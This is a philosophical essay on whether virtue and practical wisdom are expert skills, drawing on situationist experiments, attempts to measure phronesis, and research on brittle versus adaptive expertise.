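Swartwood (2013), in *Wisdom as an expert skill*, argues that wisdom is primarily the same kind of achievement as expert decision-making in fields such as firefighting. He rejects the assumption that experts have a single fixed goal. A fire commander has to protect the public, the crew and the property, and put out the fire, and sometimes can't do all of these. She must decide what it means to fight this fire well. Swartwood thinks a wise person does the same with life as a whole, using both quick intuition and slower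 reflection.

Stichter answers that the commander has several fixed goals instead of one, so she has to balance them but doesn't have to ask whether they are worth having. This is true but incomplete. A commander who decides whether to risk two of her crew for one trapped resident is comparing the value of different things, much as Wolf's wise person does. The difference is that somebody else has given her a short list of things to compare, and nobody gives us such a list for life.

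Stichter's better objection is that the aim of living well is too broad and vague to give people the feedback a skill needs. A fire commander sees whether the fire goes out, but a woman who gives up music to raise four children never sees the life she would have had as a musician. If she is unhappy at fifty, she can't tell whether she chose wrongly or had bad luck.

Cheng-hung Tsai, whose 2020 article Schuster discusses, defends the view that wisdom is a skill by arguing that ordinary skills also require deliberation about ends. The general end of swimming is to move comfortably in water, but a racer and a patient recovering from an injury have to specify it differently. Even a chess master has to choose sensible goals, which don't include beating a supercomputer. Tsai concludes that deliberating about ends can't be what separates wisdom from skill.

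Schuster objects that Tsai's view makes the standards too personal. Swimming one length of a 25-metre pool may be a suitable goal for a beginner, but reaching it doesn't make her a skilled swimmer. A chess master who holds out for forty moves against a supercomputer has shown great skill even if he loses. In both cases we judge the skill by a standard that the person didn't choose. If virtue worked as Tsai suggests, a selfish man could set himself a very low standard of generosity, meet it, and count as virtuous. Tsai could answer that the man has specified his end badly, but Tsai would then need a standard for specifying ends well, and it isn't enough that an end suits the person's abilities.

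More recently, Stichter (2023) has moved towards his opponents, suggesting that wisdom may be the product of several interrelated skills, which people use to reflect on their own idea of a flourishing life. This makes the problem of feedback easier, since each skill could have a narrower aim. One might be noticing when one's goals conflict, as when a man says his family comes first but sees his daughter only twice a year. Another might be noticing who benefits from an ideal. For example, a wife who has learned that obedience is a woman's virtue can get better at asking where she learned it. Stichter cites Nancy Snow's work on how mistaken ideas about women and enslaved people produced lists of "virtues" for them that suited the people in power.

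In *Practice for Wisdom*, Swartwood recommends critical reflection on particular cases, which might provide feedback of the same kind. A man who would leave his sick mother for a job abroad, but would never leave a sick son, has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or change his mind. People can surely improve at this kind of reflection. But a consistent swindler would pass such tests, so they can expose bad ends only in people who already have some good ones.

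If Stichter's new suggestion is right, he conceded too much earlier. The ability to judge ends would itself consist of skills, and virtue might be entirely a matter of skill. But if consistency and self-knowledge aren't enough to tell good ends from bad, his suggestion leaves something out.

### One virtue instead of many

In *Phronesis as Ethical Expertise*, De Caro, Vaccarezza and Niccoli go further than Swartwood. They hold that a virtuous person has only one virtue, practical wisdom, which they understand as a general ethical expertise. They think we call this expertise courage when someone is in danger and generosity when someone has something to give. Socrates held a similar view, but he identified wisdom with knowledge, while De Caro and colleagues think it involves emotion as much as reason.

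Their view avoids a difficulty in Aristotle's doctrine that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others. They describe a wise person as an expert in at least some parts of moral life who recognises where she falls short and wants to improve there. The resistance fighter who is unfaithful to his wife could count as wise if he admits that he treats her badly and tries to change, but not if he thinks his courage excuses him. This seems fairer than demanding that people have every virtue. But it makes wisdom depend heavily on wanting to improve, and someone can sincerely want to improve for decades without doing so.

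De Caro and colleagues find some support for their view in how we admire people. If we learn that a brilliant mathematician is hopeless at chess, we admire her mathematics as much as before. If we learn that a patient and tolerant colleague lied to the boss to get ahead of a rival, we admire him less overall. They infer that we were admiring his general wisdom and not a separate trait of patience. A simpler explanation is that the lie makes us suspect his patience was also a way of getting ahead. People also tend to let one impression of a person colour the rest, so we may judge someone's character as a whole even if their traits are separate.

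They also point out that we assume a basic decency in everyone we deal with. In their example, Mary starts talking to Henry at a beach party, and she can't take him seriously unless she assumes that he won't hurt her and knows the ordinary rules of politeness. This is true, but she is assuming very little. A man can be safe to talk to at a party without having any single quality that would also make him brave or generous.

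De Caro, Bina and colleagues (2025) later apply the view to doctors in *Virtue Monism and Medical Practice*. They hold that wisdom is necessary and sufficient for virtue and consists of four skills: moral perception, moral deliberation, emotion regulation and moral motivation. They think medicine shows the need for wisdom especially well because each hard clinical case is unique, and a doctor who relied on a separate habit for each virtue might have no habit that fits. For example, if a patient who is frightened of his family refuses a blood transfusion, his doctor has to notice his fear, work out what he himself wants, control her own impatience, and care enough to come back when his family has gone home.

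The first three abilities on the list could well be skills. Motivation is harder to include, because people can have a skill and choose not to use it, and it makes little sense to say that a doctor is highly skilled at being morally motivated but has decided not to be. The list also doesn't clearly include the ability to judge ends. Moral deliberation may include it, but then calling moral deliberation a skill assumes what Hacker-Wright denies.

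### The well-cooked egg

Schuster raises a different problem for anyone who combines the skill model with a certain kind of virtue ethics. Rosalind Hursthouse holds that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. This claim can be read in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, asking what a virtuous person would do is the best way to find out what is right. A utilitarian, who thinks that right acts are those that produce the most happiness, could agree with that. In the strong sense, the act is right *because* a virtuous person would do it. Schuster argues that virtue ethics needs the strong sense to be a distinctive theory.

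But we judge whether someone is skilled by what she produces. A good fried egg, cooked sunny side up, has set whites and a runny yolk. A good cook doesn't need a recipe and may be unable to explain how she knows when to take the pan off the heat. We still call her a good cook because her eggs reliably meet this standard, a standard that doesn't depend on who cooked them. If her yolks were always hard, she wouldn't be good at cooking eggs this way, however much people admired her. Schuster says the same of builders, cyclists and speakers of French. Independent standards also help explain how people learn a skill, since a beginner can look at her egg and see what went wrong.

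Virtue ethicists therefore face a dilemma. If they say that virtue is like skill, they should judge virtuous people by standards that don't depend on those people, and they lose what made their theory distinctive. If they insist that virtuous people set the standard, they have to give up the comparison with skill, and they can't use cooks and cyclists to explain how virtuous people reason. Schuster thinks Swartwood gives up the distinctive theory, while Stichter keeps the kind of virtue it needs but can't explain it by comparing it to skill.

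One answer is that virtue does have an independent standard: a flourishing human life. Schuster replies that this is nothing like a runny yolk, because virtuous people keep revising their idea of a flourishing life and adapt it to themselves. Another answer is that some skills lack independent standards too. Jazz has no equivalent of the runny yolk, and a great pianist can change what counts as playing well. But other musicians accept the change because they come to hear what is good about the new way of playing, not merely because she plays that way. Similarly, when a kind woman sits with a dying neighbour, her act is good because he is frightened and wants company. It seems odd to add that it is good because she is the sort of person who does it.

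Schuster concludes that we could keep the skill model and accept independent moral standards. He quotes Philippa Foot, who wrote that we don't need to know what kind of man could give Hitler's or Stalin's orders before we call what was done wicked. This is convincing, but it means that the skill model can't tell us what the standards are. A cook learns to meet the standard for eggs, but if people preferred hard yolks, she would have to learn that from them.

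### Attempts to measure practical wisdom

If practical wisdom is a real ability, psychologists should be able to find it. The largest effort comes from the Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues at the University of Birmingham. Darnell, Fowers and Kristjánsson (2022), in *A multifunction approach to assessing Aristotelian phronesis (practical wisdom)*, complain that psychologists had developed measures of wisdom piecemeal, without a guiding theory, and use a model based on Aristotle instead. The model, described in the Jubilee Centre report *Phronesis: Using an Aristotelian Model as a Research Tool*, gives wisdom four functions. A wise person sees what is morally at stake, decides between conflicting considerations, regulates her emotions, and has a "blueprint", or general idea, of a good life.

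The Jubilee Centre first tested the model in a study of adults and a study of adolescents. *Phronesis: Developing and Validating a Short Measure of Practical Wisdom* reports that the resulting questionnaire took more than 45 minutes to complete and was complicated to score, so the researchers started again with a shorter one. They tested it on about 4,000 people in nationally representative samples from Britain and the United States, according to the centre's *New Short Phronesis Measure*.

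The results didn't match the theory neatly. In *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?*, McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjansson (2025) looked for groups of answers that tended to go together and found ten components instead of four. The model fitted the British and American answers about equally well, but Kristjansson, McLoughlin and Thoma (2023) report that Americans scored higher on almost every component, for unclear reasons. Americans may be wiser than the British, but they may also be readier to describe themselves favourably, and people can report excellent judgement without having it.

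The blueprint matters most here because it concerns ends. In *Promoting Human Development through Virtue*, Villacís and Vaccarezza (2025) call it the most complex part of the model and admit that it is controversial. In *Endorsing Research on the Aristotelian Phronesis Model*, Fowers (2025), who helped develop the model, calls for other ways of measuring it, including interviews and similar qualitative research. A questionnaire can show whether someone has a clear idea of a good life, but researchers would have to decide for themselves whether that idea is a good one.

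Swartwood's *Can We Measure Practical Wisdom?* turns this into a general argument that existing tests don't measure practical wisdom. Psychologists can measure expertise in chess because they can tell who wins. They found that the ability to choose the best move in a given position correlates closely with a player's ranking, while performance on general memory tests correlates with it weakly at best. Without the rankings, they might have used the memory tests and never discovered the mistake.

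In a study of more than 3,000 American teachers, researchers assigned pupils to teachers at random. A measure that included the past results of a teacher's pupils predicted how much the new pupils would learn. Trained observers also watched videos of the teachers and rated them on accepted good practices, such as giving useful feedback, but these ratings did not predict pupils' learning well. A sharp comment may help one pupil and discourage another, so it is hard to recognise useful feedback without knowing its effect.

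Swartwood then imagines a game called Mess, which uses a chessboard but has no checkmate. The winner is the player whose moves form the most coherent and beautiful strategy, and people disagree about which strategies those are. Nobody could design a reliable test of skill at Mess. He thinks life is more like Mess than like chess. Tests of wisdom may pick out things that wise people need, such as seeing another person's point of view, but these don't show that someone is wise, just as knowing how a bishop moves doesn't show that someone is a chess master.

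Swartwood argues this even though he also thinks wisdom is an expert skill. The two views are consistent, because an ability can exist even if no one can measure it. But the evidence that makes the comparison with firefighters attractive comes from fields where researchers can tell who succeeds.

### What would show that wisdom is a separate ability

The philosopher Christian Miller doubts that one trait performs all the functions that philosophers assign to practical wisdom. In *Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom* (2021), he asks why noticing what matters, settling conflicts and choosing good ends should all belong to a single ability. They might be separate abilities that happen to be useful together, or the moral virtues might perform these functions themselves. In *Challenges Facing the Appeal to Practical Wisdom in Medicine and Beyond* (2025), he sets out, but doesn't try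 to resolve, five challenges for anyone who relies on the idea. They concern whether practical wisdom exists, what it is, and whether it connects people with objective general truths about how to act.

In *Practical wisdom in medicine*, Kaldjian, Kristjánsson and McLoughlin (2026) reply to philosophers who would drop the idea of practical wisdom as redundant. They argue that wisdom integrates goals, perception, the virtues, deliberation, emotion and motivation, citing evidence from medical practitioners and the survey of British and American adults. The survey can show that people who report one of these strengths tend to report the others, but that doesn't establish that the strengths are a single quality, since height and weight are also correlated and yet distinct.

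Other data, however, favour Miller's suspicion. *Wisdom reconsidered* followed 499 North American adults for a year and asked how they had thought about difficult experiences. They reported how far they had recognised the limits of their knowledge, expected change, considered other points of view and looked for a compromise. The study found that a model in which these features influence one another fitted the answers better than one in which they all come from a single underlying trait. But it didn't examine whether the participants were pursuing good ends.

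Better evidence that wisdom is a separate ability would come from people who are honest, kind, brave and intelligent but keep choosing badly when good things conflict. One might repeatedly give up time with her children to serve on committees that hardly need her. If a test of wisdom identified such people when tests of intelligence and kindness did not, it would be measuring something those tests miss. It would also help if training people to weigh one good against another improved these choices without changing their other abilities. Kristjánsson (2021) has called for research of this general kind in *Twenty-two testable hypotheses about phronesis*.

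Aristotle's followers would have trouble using the first sort of evidence, because they think nobody fully has the virtues without wisdom. If the woman on the committees isn't wise, they would say that her kindness to her children was never complete. The more closely they tie wisdom to the virtues, the harder it is for any study to show that wisdom is something more than those virtues.

Researchers would also need a way to tell good choices from bad ones that didn't depend on the test. They could use cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the tennis player and the accident, but most people would pass. They could ask people ten years later whether they had chosen well, but swindlers who were content with their lives would also say yes. They could check any test by considering how the mercenary surgeon would score. He notices what his patients are feeling, deliberates carefully, keeps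 his temper and has a very clear idea of the life he wants, so a test that gives him a high score is measuring cleverness.

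## What experiments show about the reach of expertise and the stability of character

Questionnaires about wisdom rely on self-reports, but psychologists have also observed how people act when a stranger needs help or when they have a chance to cheat. Some results suggest that small changes in a situation affect behavior more than character does. If the conscientious surgeon is honest with patients but not with a committee that wants misleading figures, she lacks the firm character that Aristotle required for virtue. Comparing virtue with skill won't help defend the idea of firm character if skills are just as unreliable outside familiar surroundings.

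### The case against character

From 1998, the philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman used such experiments to attack virtue ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains that they had in mind what Doris calls global character traits, which people show reliably both when the same kind of situation recurs and across very different situations that call for them. A temperate man, for example, always eats moderately at restaurants and also drinks moderately at weddings. Doris accepts that people behave steadily when a situation recurs, and thinks they have local traits, such as honesty in the courtroom. He denies that most people's honesty extends much further.

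In one experiment, 88 per cent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped someone pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 per cent of those who had found nothing. Later researchers had trouble replicating this result, though many other studies have found that mood affects helping. In another experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, 65 per cent of participants obeyed instructions to give an innocent person what they believed were lethal electric shocks. But when two authority figures contradicted each other, participants stopped almost at once.

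Most people behaved well in some conditions, but Harman and Doris object that their behavior depended on the wrong things. A compassionate person should not have to find a dime before she helps someone, and a woman's screams should matter more to her than a stranger's indifference. Harman and Doris conclude that most people lack the traditional virtues and vices, though Doris allows that a few may have them.

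Harman also thinks that we believe in character because of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain conduct by people's traits and overlook their circumstances. Clarke replies in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* that there are good reasons to doubt that the effects found in experiments pervade our everyday judgements of one another. This weakens Harman's explanation of why we believe in character, but it doesn't explain why so few people went to help the woman.

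In *Comments on Stichter’s The Skillfulness of Virtue*, Alfano says that almost none of the most baffling experimental findings have replicated, such as the claim that holding a warm mug makes people kinder. He finds the influence of bystanders easier to understand, because someone who sees others ignoring a noise may infer that they have already checked. Outside the laboratory, researchers studied 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries and found that somebody intervened in 91 per cent of cases. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so a victim could expect help even though most bystanders gave none.

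### Seminarians in a hurry

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) reports a famous experiment held at Princeton in December 1970. Students at a theological seminary were asked to prepare a short talk and then walk to another building to record it. Some were to talk about jobs for seminary graduates and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass by a wounded man and a Samaritan stops to help. Before they left, an assistant told some students that they were late, some to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

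The results for the 40 students in the analysis were:

| Degree of hurry | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Intermediate | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| High | 10 | 1 (10%) |

The groups were uneven because of an error in assigning students. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but the figure of 63 per cent comes from only eight people, so we can infer little from it about how often unhurried seminarians would stop.

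In Darley and Batson's study, 53 per cent of the students preparing to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few students even a large real effect could easily have failed to reach significance. People often cite the study as showing that thinking about the parable makes no difference, a conclusion the psychologist Anthony Greenwald criticised in 1975. Darley and Batson themselves noted that the results leaned towards an effect, but elsewhere in the article they wrote as though there were none.

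The researchers also measured the students' religious attitudes, which did not predict who would help. Among the 16 who did help, attitudes seemed to affect how they helped. Students with strictly orthodox beliefs were more likely to insist on their own plan, such as taking the man for coffee, even when he kept saying he only needed to rest. This finding is weak because the group was very small and the researchers looked for the pattern only after seeing the data. But the fault it describes is familiar, and a student who won't listen to the person he is helping also falls short of full compassion.

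The interviews afterwards make the hurried students look less heartless. Almost all of them mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help, but some seem not to have realised this as they passed him. Others arrived looking anxious. They were hurrying because an experimenter was depending on them, so Darley and Batson suggest that "conflict, rather than callousness" can explain why they didn't stop. These students may have noticed what was at stake and still made the wrong choice. A surgeon running to a patient who has stopped breathing would be right to pass the man in the doorway, though she could shout to a porter on her way, but being late to record a talk wasn't a good enough reason to pass him.

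### Children who cheated

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May did the largest early study of honesty, giving nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal. Children could change their answers while marking their own tests, exaggerate their athletics results, or keep coins used in a puzzle. Most were honest in some situations and dishonest in others. Results on different kinds of test had an average correlation of about 0.23, so results on one kind accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in results on another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a single fixed trait.

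In 1963, the psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed their data and found signs of a modest general tendency to be honest or dishonest. The correlation between two single tests is a poor guide to such a tendency, because any one result depends partly on chance, as one spelling question says little about how well a child spells. If two tests typically have a correlation of *r*, the totals from two sets of *k* similar tests should have a correlation of

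*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If the average correlation between single tests (*r*) is 0.23, the correlation between total scores on two sets of nine tests is about 0.73. So a child who cheats more than her classmates on nine tests will probably do so on nine others.

Doris thinks that we cannot predict from such averages what a person will do on a particular occasion. Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2017), in *Challenging Doris' Attack on Aggregation*, reply that averaged behaviour is highly predictable and that people differ in global virtues. Whether average behaviour or behaviour on one occasion matters more depends on the purpose. A shopkeeper hiring a cashier for a year should care about her average behaviour, but if he leaves the safe open for one night, he needs to know what she will do that night.

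People can differ in character without being virtuous. A boy who cheats on a third of his tests is reliably more honest than one who cheats on two thirds, but nobody would call him honest. Fleeson and Jayawickreme's evidence is therefore a good answer to Harman's suggestion that there may be no such thing as character, but it doesn't show that most people's characters are good.

Conduct that looks inconsistent to an observer may also make sense to the person acting. A girl might cheat at arithmetic because she fears her father's reaction to a bad mark, yet never steal money because it doesn't tempt her. The psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues found such patterns among children at a summer camp. One child, for example, seldom responded to teasing with verbal aggression, while another responded differently. They explain these patterns by what each situation means to the child. But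 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that stable patterns like these need not be virtues. It also describes Christian Miller's view that most people have mixed traits, which extend across many situations but are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices.

### Rare virtues and learnable skills

Many defenders of virtue ethics reply that virtue is rare, so they would expect most people to behave badly in these experiments. Plato and Aristotle already thought virtue was rare, so the reply wasn't invented to escape the evidence. A theory of virtue can be true even if most people lack virtue, just as a theory of good chess can be true even if most people play badly.

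This protects virtue ethics as an account of what people should aim at. But Aristotle also claimed to know how people become good. If hardly anyone becomes good, good upbringing may also be rare, or it may not work as he thought. The experiments can't settle which, because the researchers didn't compare people who had been brought up well with people who hadn't.

Stichter's reply is more hopeful. He points out that psychologists who doubt that people have global traits don't doubt that they can acquire skills. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. Researchers have found that drink, bad light and talking on the phone make people drive worse. Some of these effects were surprising, but nobody concludes that competent driving doesn't exist. People learn to adjust, for example by slowing down on ice. According to Alfano, Stichter treats the findings of social psychology as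 a list of things to work on. Someone who has read about the unresponsive stranger, for example, could decide in advance to get up and look if she hears a cry and nobody moves.

This advice is sensible and would probably have helped some of Darley and Batson's students, but it assumes that what people learn in one setting will help them in others. A woman who has resolved to get up when she hears a cry may still say nothing when her manager humiliates a colleague in a meeting, even though everyone there, too, is waiting for someone else to act.

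### Kilov on brittle expertise

The philosopher Daniel Kilov thinks that skills usually fail to carry over in this way. Kilov, in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, argues that experts often can't transfer their ability to similar fields, adapt poorly to changes within their own field, and sometimes do worse than novices when something new happens. In 2023 he turned this into an argument against the skill model:

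1. A virtue must lead people to act well in varied and unfamiliar situations.
2. Expert skill is narrow and often fails in unfamiliar situations.
3. So virtues are not expert skills.

Kilov illustrates the second step with a well-known story about the *Sphex*, a digger wasp. The wasp leaves its prey outside its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch the prey. If someone moves the prey a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, supposedly every time the prey is moved. Kilov admits that real wasps don't always do this. He then imagines a wasp with a separate routine for every difficulty it has met so far, which would look flexible until it met a new difficulty. Kilov thinks experts are like this second wasp, except that they have an enormous number of routines.

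Kilov suggests that specialisation may make experts brittle. The shape that makes a corkscrew better than a pocketknife at opening wine also makes it useless for most other jobs. If he is right, more practice of the same kind won't solve the problem. Stichter's comparison with icy roads also would not apply, since ice interferes with a skill the driver already has, while Kilov's experts fail because of how they became good.

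### How strong the evidence is

Some of Kilov's evidence comes from students. When someone throws a coin straight up, the only force on it after it leaves the hand is gravity, if we ignore the air, but most people think that the force of the throw is still pushing it upwards. John Clement reported in 1982 that only 12 per cent of students starting a college mechanics course gave the right answer, and only 28 per cent did at the end. Most students were still wrong after the course, but the proportion who were right had more than doubled, and a student who has taken one course is not an expert. Kilov includes students because defenders of the skill model say that virtue, like skill, comes in degrees. That is a fair reason, but the study can't show that experts are brittle, since physicists get the problem right.

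Kilov also calls the wine tasters in a study by Gil Morrot and colleagues experts, but they were 54 undergraduates studying winemaking at the University of Bordeaux. They described a white wine that the researchers had coloured with an odourless red dye, using words that normally describe the smell of red wine. Professionals might make the same mistake, but this experiment didn't test them.

A 1977 study by Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider shows more clearly that training can do harm. People spent thousands of trials practising spotting letters from one group among letters from another. The researchers then swapped the groups, so people had to look for the letters they had learned to ignore. They did worse than when they first started, and took almost 2,500 trials to regain a standard that had originally taken 1,500. Practice had evidently trained their attention so thoroughly that they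 couldn't simply redirect it. A soldier who has learned to treat every fast-approaching car as a threat may have similar trouble when he comes home. But spotting letters is a very simple skill, and ordinary life seldom reverses exactly what a person has learned.

Robert Sternberg and Peter Frensch had expert and novice bridge players play altered versions of the game against a computer. Superficial changes, such as new names for the suits, did not especially trouble the experts. They had more trouble when the researchers changed the structure of the game, so that whoever had played the lowest card led the next round instead of whoever had won the last one. This change disrupted the experts' play more than the novices', because the experts' strategies depended on the old rule. However, the experts did not necessarily play worse than the novices, since they started from a higher standard.

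This distinction helps us think about virtue. If a man is honest with neighbours but not with foreigners, a superficial change has altered his behaviour, and we would doubt that he was ever really honest. A decent doctor's mistakes count less against her if she makes them in a field hospital, where she can no longer do everything possible for the patient in front of her.

The chess evidence partly supports Kilov and partly counts against him. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave players positions with a familiar winning pattern and a shorter, less familiar win. Many experts saw the familiar pattern and missed the shorter win, doing no better on the problem than much weaker players normally would. But the effect shrank as players became more expert, and the researchers concluded that the inflexibility of experts becomes more of a myth as their expertise grows. If expertise made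 people narrower, as the comparison with the corkscrew suggests, the very best players should have been the most inflexible.

Kilov gives other examples. Professional baseball players failed to hit pitches from the Olympic softball pitcher Jennie Finch, although her pitches were slower than those they hit every week. Experienced accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. Neither surgeons' years of practice nor the number of keyhole operations they had done predicted how well they performed on a training simulator. Some firefighters have died running from a fire because they kept carrying their heavy tools, against explicit instructions to drop them. This last example is awkward for Swartwood, who models wisdom on the decisions of fire commanders.

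However, softball differs from baseball, and a simulator differs from a real patient. These examples show that a skill can be narrower than it looks, but they don't show how narrow *moral* skill would be. The accountants and firefighters are a bigger problem for the skill model, because what they had learned led them to make mistakes in their own fields.

### Practice that carries over

One reply Kilov considers is that only the greatest experts are flexible, just as only a few people are virtuous. He answers that great skill is not rare, since many surgeons and carpenters are excellent, and that such a high standard would put virtue out of almost everyone's reach. Another reply is that experts may stumble at first but then adapt faster than other people. He accepts that they sometimes do, but points to the letter-spotting study, where practice slowed people down.

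Research on adaptive expertise offers a better reply. In the 1980s, Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who are fast and accurate at familiar tasks, from adaptive experts, who understand why their methods work and can invent new ones. When the eggs run out, a routine cook gives up on the cake, while an adaptive cook considers what the eggs were for and finds something else to bind the mixture. Hatano and Inagaki thought people were more likely to become adaptive if their tasks varied, if they could experiment without losing a reward, and if those around them valued understanding.

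Susan Barnett and Barbara Koslowski later gave unfamiliar problems about running restaurants to experienced restaurant managers and to business consultants who had never worked in one. The consultants did better, apparently because they had dealt with many kinds of business and learned to think about causes. So how narrow expertise is seems to depend partly on how people practise. Some experts also change their own field. Woodcock (2021), in *Thinking the Right Way (at the Right Time) about Virtues and Skills*, mentions musicians such as Miles Davis, who did some of his most famous work while questioning the point of making music at all.

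Moral life seems to offer the right kind of variety. A chess player sees the same board every day, but in one week a woman may have to refuse her son money, comfort a neighbour, admit a mistake at work and decide whether to report a friend. If she learns from each of these, her kindness and honesty should extend further than a surgeon's skill at a single operation. This seems to me the best answer to Kilov, because most of his evidence comes from people who practised one thing under fixed rules.

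But variety doesn't guarantee learning. A man can lose his temper in many different settings and still not have learned to control it by sixty. Feedback on moral choices is often late or misleading, so they are harder to learn from than mistakes in baking. People's lives may also be less varied than they look. The conscientious surgeon has told hundreds of patients the truth, but none of them could end her career, so those conversations didn't prepare her for the committee.

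Caring about the right things may carry over better than technique. In the field hospital, the surgeon's habits will mislead her at first, but because she wants the wounded to live, she has a reason to notice that her usual methods are failing and to ask someone who knows more. The mercenary surgeon may adapt even faster, but to whatever pays. If this is right, virtue can reach further than any particular skill, but Kilov could accept that, since something other than skill would make the difference.

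### Whether ethics professors behave better

Adaptive experts understand the reasons behind what they do, so one might expect people who study moral reasons for a living to act especially well. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a 2014 study. They surveyed ethics professors, other philosophers and professors in other subjects at American universities about matters such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with their mothers. They checked some of the answers against other evidence, including voting records and whether professors replied to emails that seemed to come from students.

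The ethicists held stricter views on some questions but did not behave clearly better on any of them. The widest gap in views was over meat. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said it was bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the non-philosophers. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the non-philosophers. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found similar results overall, except that the ethicists reported eating less meat than the other professors.

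Most of this evidence is self-reported, and ethicists may judge themselves more strictly. Some people may also take up ethics because they find it hard to behave well, and might behave worse without it. Still, if studying moral theory greatly improved people's conduct, some sign of it should have appeared.

This fits Ryle's view that a person can know a maxim without seeing when it applies. His chess player knew every maxim and still played stupidly. Similarly, an ethicist may have an excellent theory of promises and fail to notice that a student at her door is about to cry. Theory can even make it harder to notice what someone needs. Woodcock suggests that a generous person who stops to consider how helping others contributes to a good life will be distracted from the person who needs help.

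But lack of know-how can't explain the findings about meat, since everyone knows how to order a meal without it. Those ethicists lacked motivation, or perhaps didn't quite believe their own arguments. The study therefore shows that theory and conduct can diverge, but not how much of good conduct is skill.

### A direct test of moral skill

To settle how far moral skill reaches, researchers would have to train people in something moral and see how they behaved in other situations, rather than study bridge players or professors. For example, they could randomly assign several hundred newly qualified doctors to three groups. One group would repeatedly practise a single task, such as telling a patient about a mistake in treatment. A second would spend the same number of hours being honest in many different situations, with patients, managers and colleagues, and discussing why honesty mattered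 in each. The third would get no extra training.

Some months later, the researchers would test all three groups without warning, using actors whom the doctors took for real patients and colleagues. Some tests would resemble the training. In others, a manager would ask the doctor to approve misleading figures, or a cashier would hand her too much change. In at least one, the trained response would be wrong, such as when a visitor asks about a patient's private diagnosis. Each doctor would face several tests, since Hartshorne and May's data show that one result reveals little. Assessors who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to would judge the results, using cases on which nearly everyone agrees. The doctors would have to consent in advance to some deception.

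If Kilov is right, both trained groups should improve mainly at what they practised, and the doctors with the narrowest training might tell the visitor too much. If varied practice produces adaptive moral skill, the second group should also do better with the manager and the cashier. The researchers could then include some tests in which doing the right thing would disadvantage the doctor, and others in which the doctor seemed to be unobserved. A doctor who returned the extra change only when the manager was watching would have learned how to be honest without becoming an honest person.
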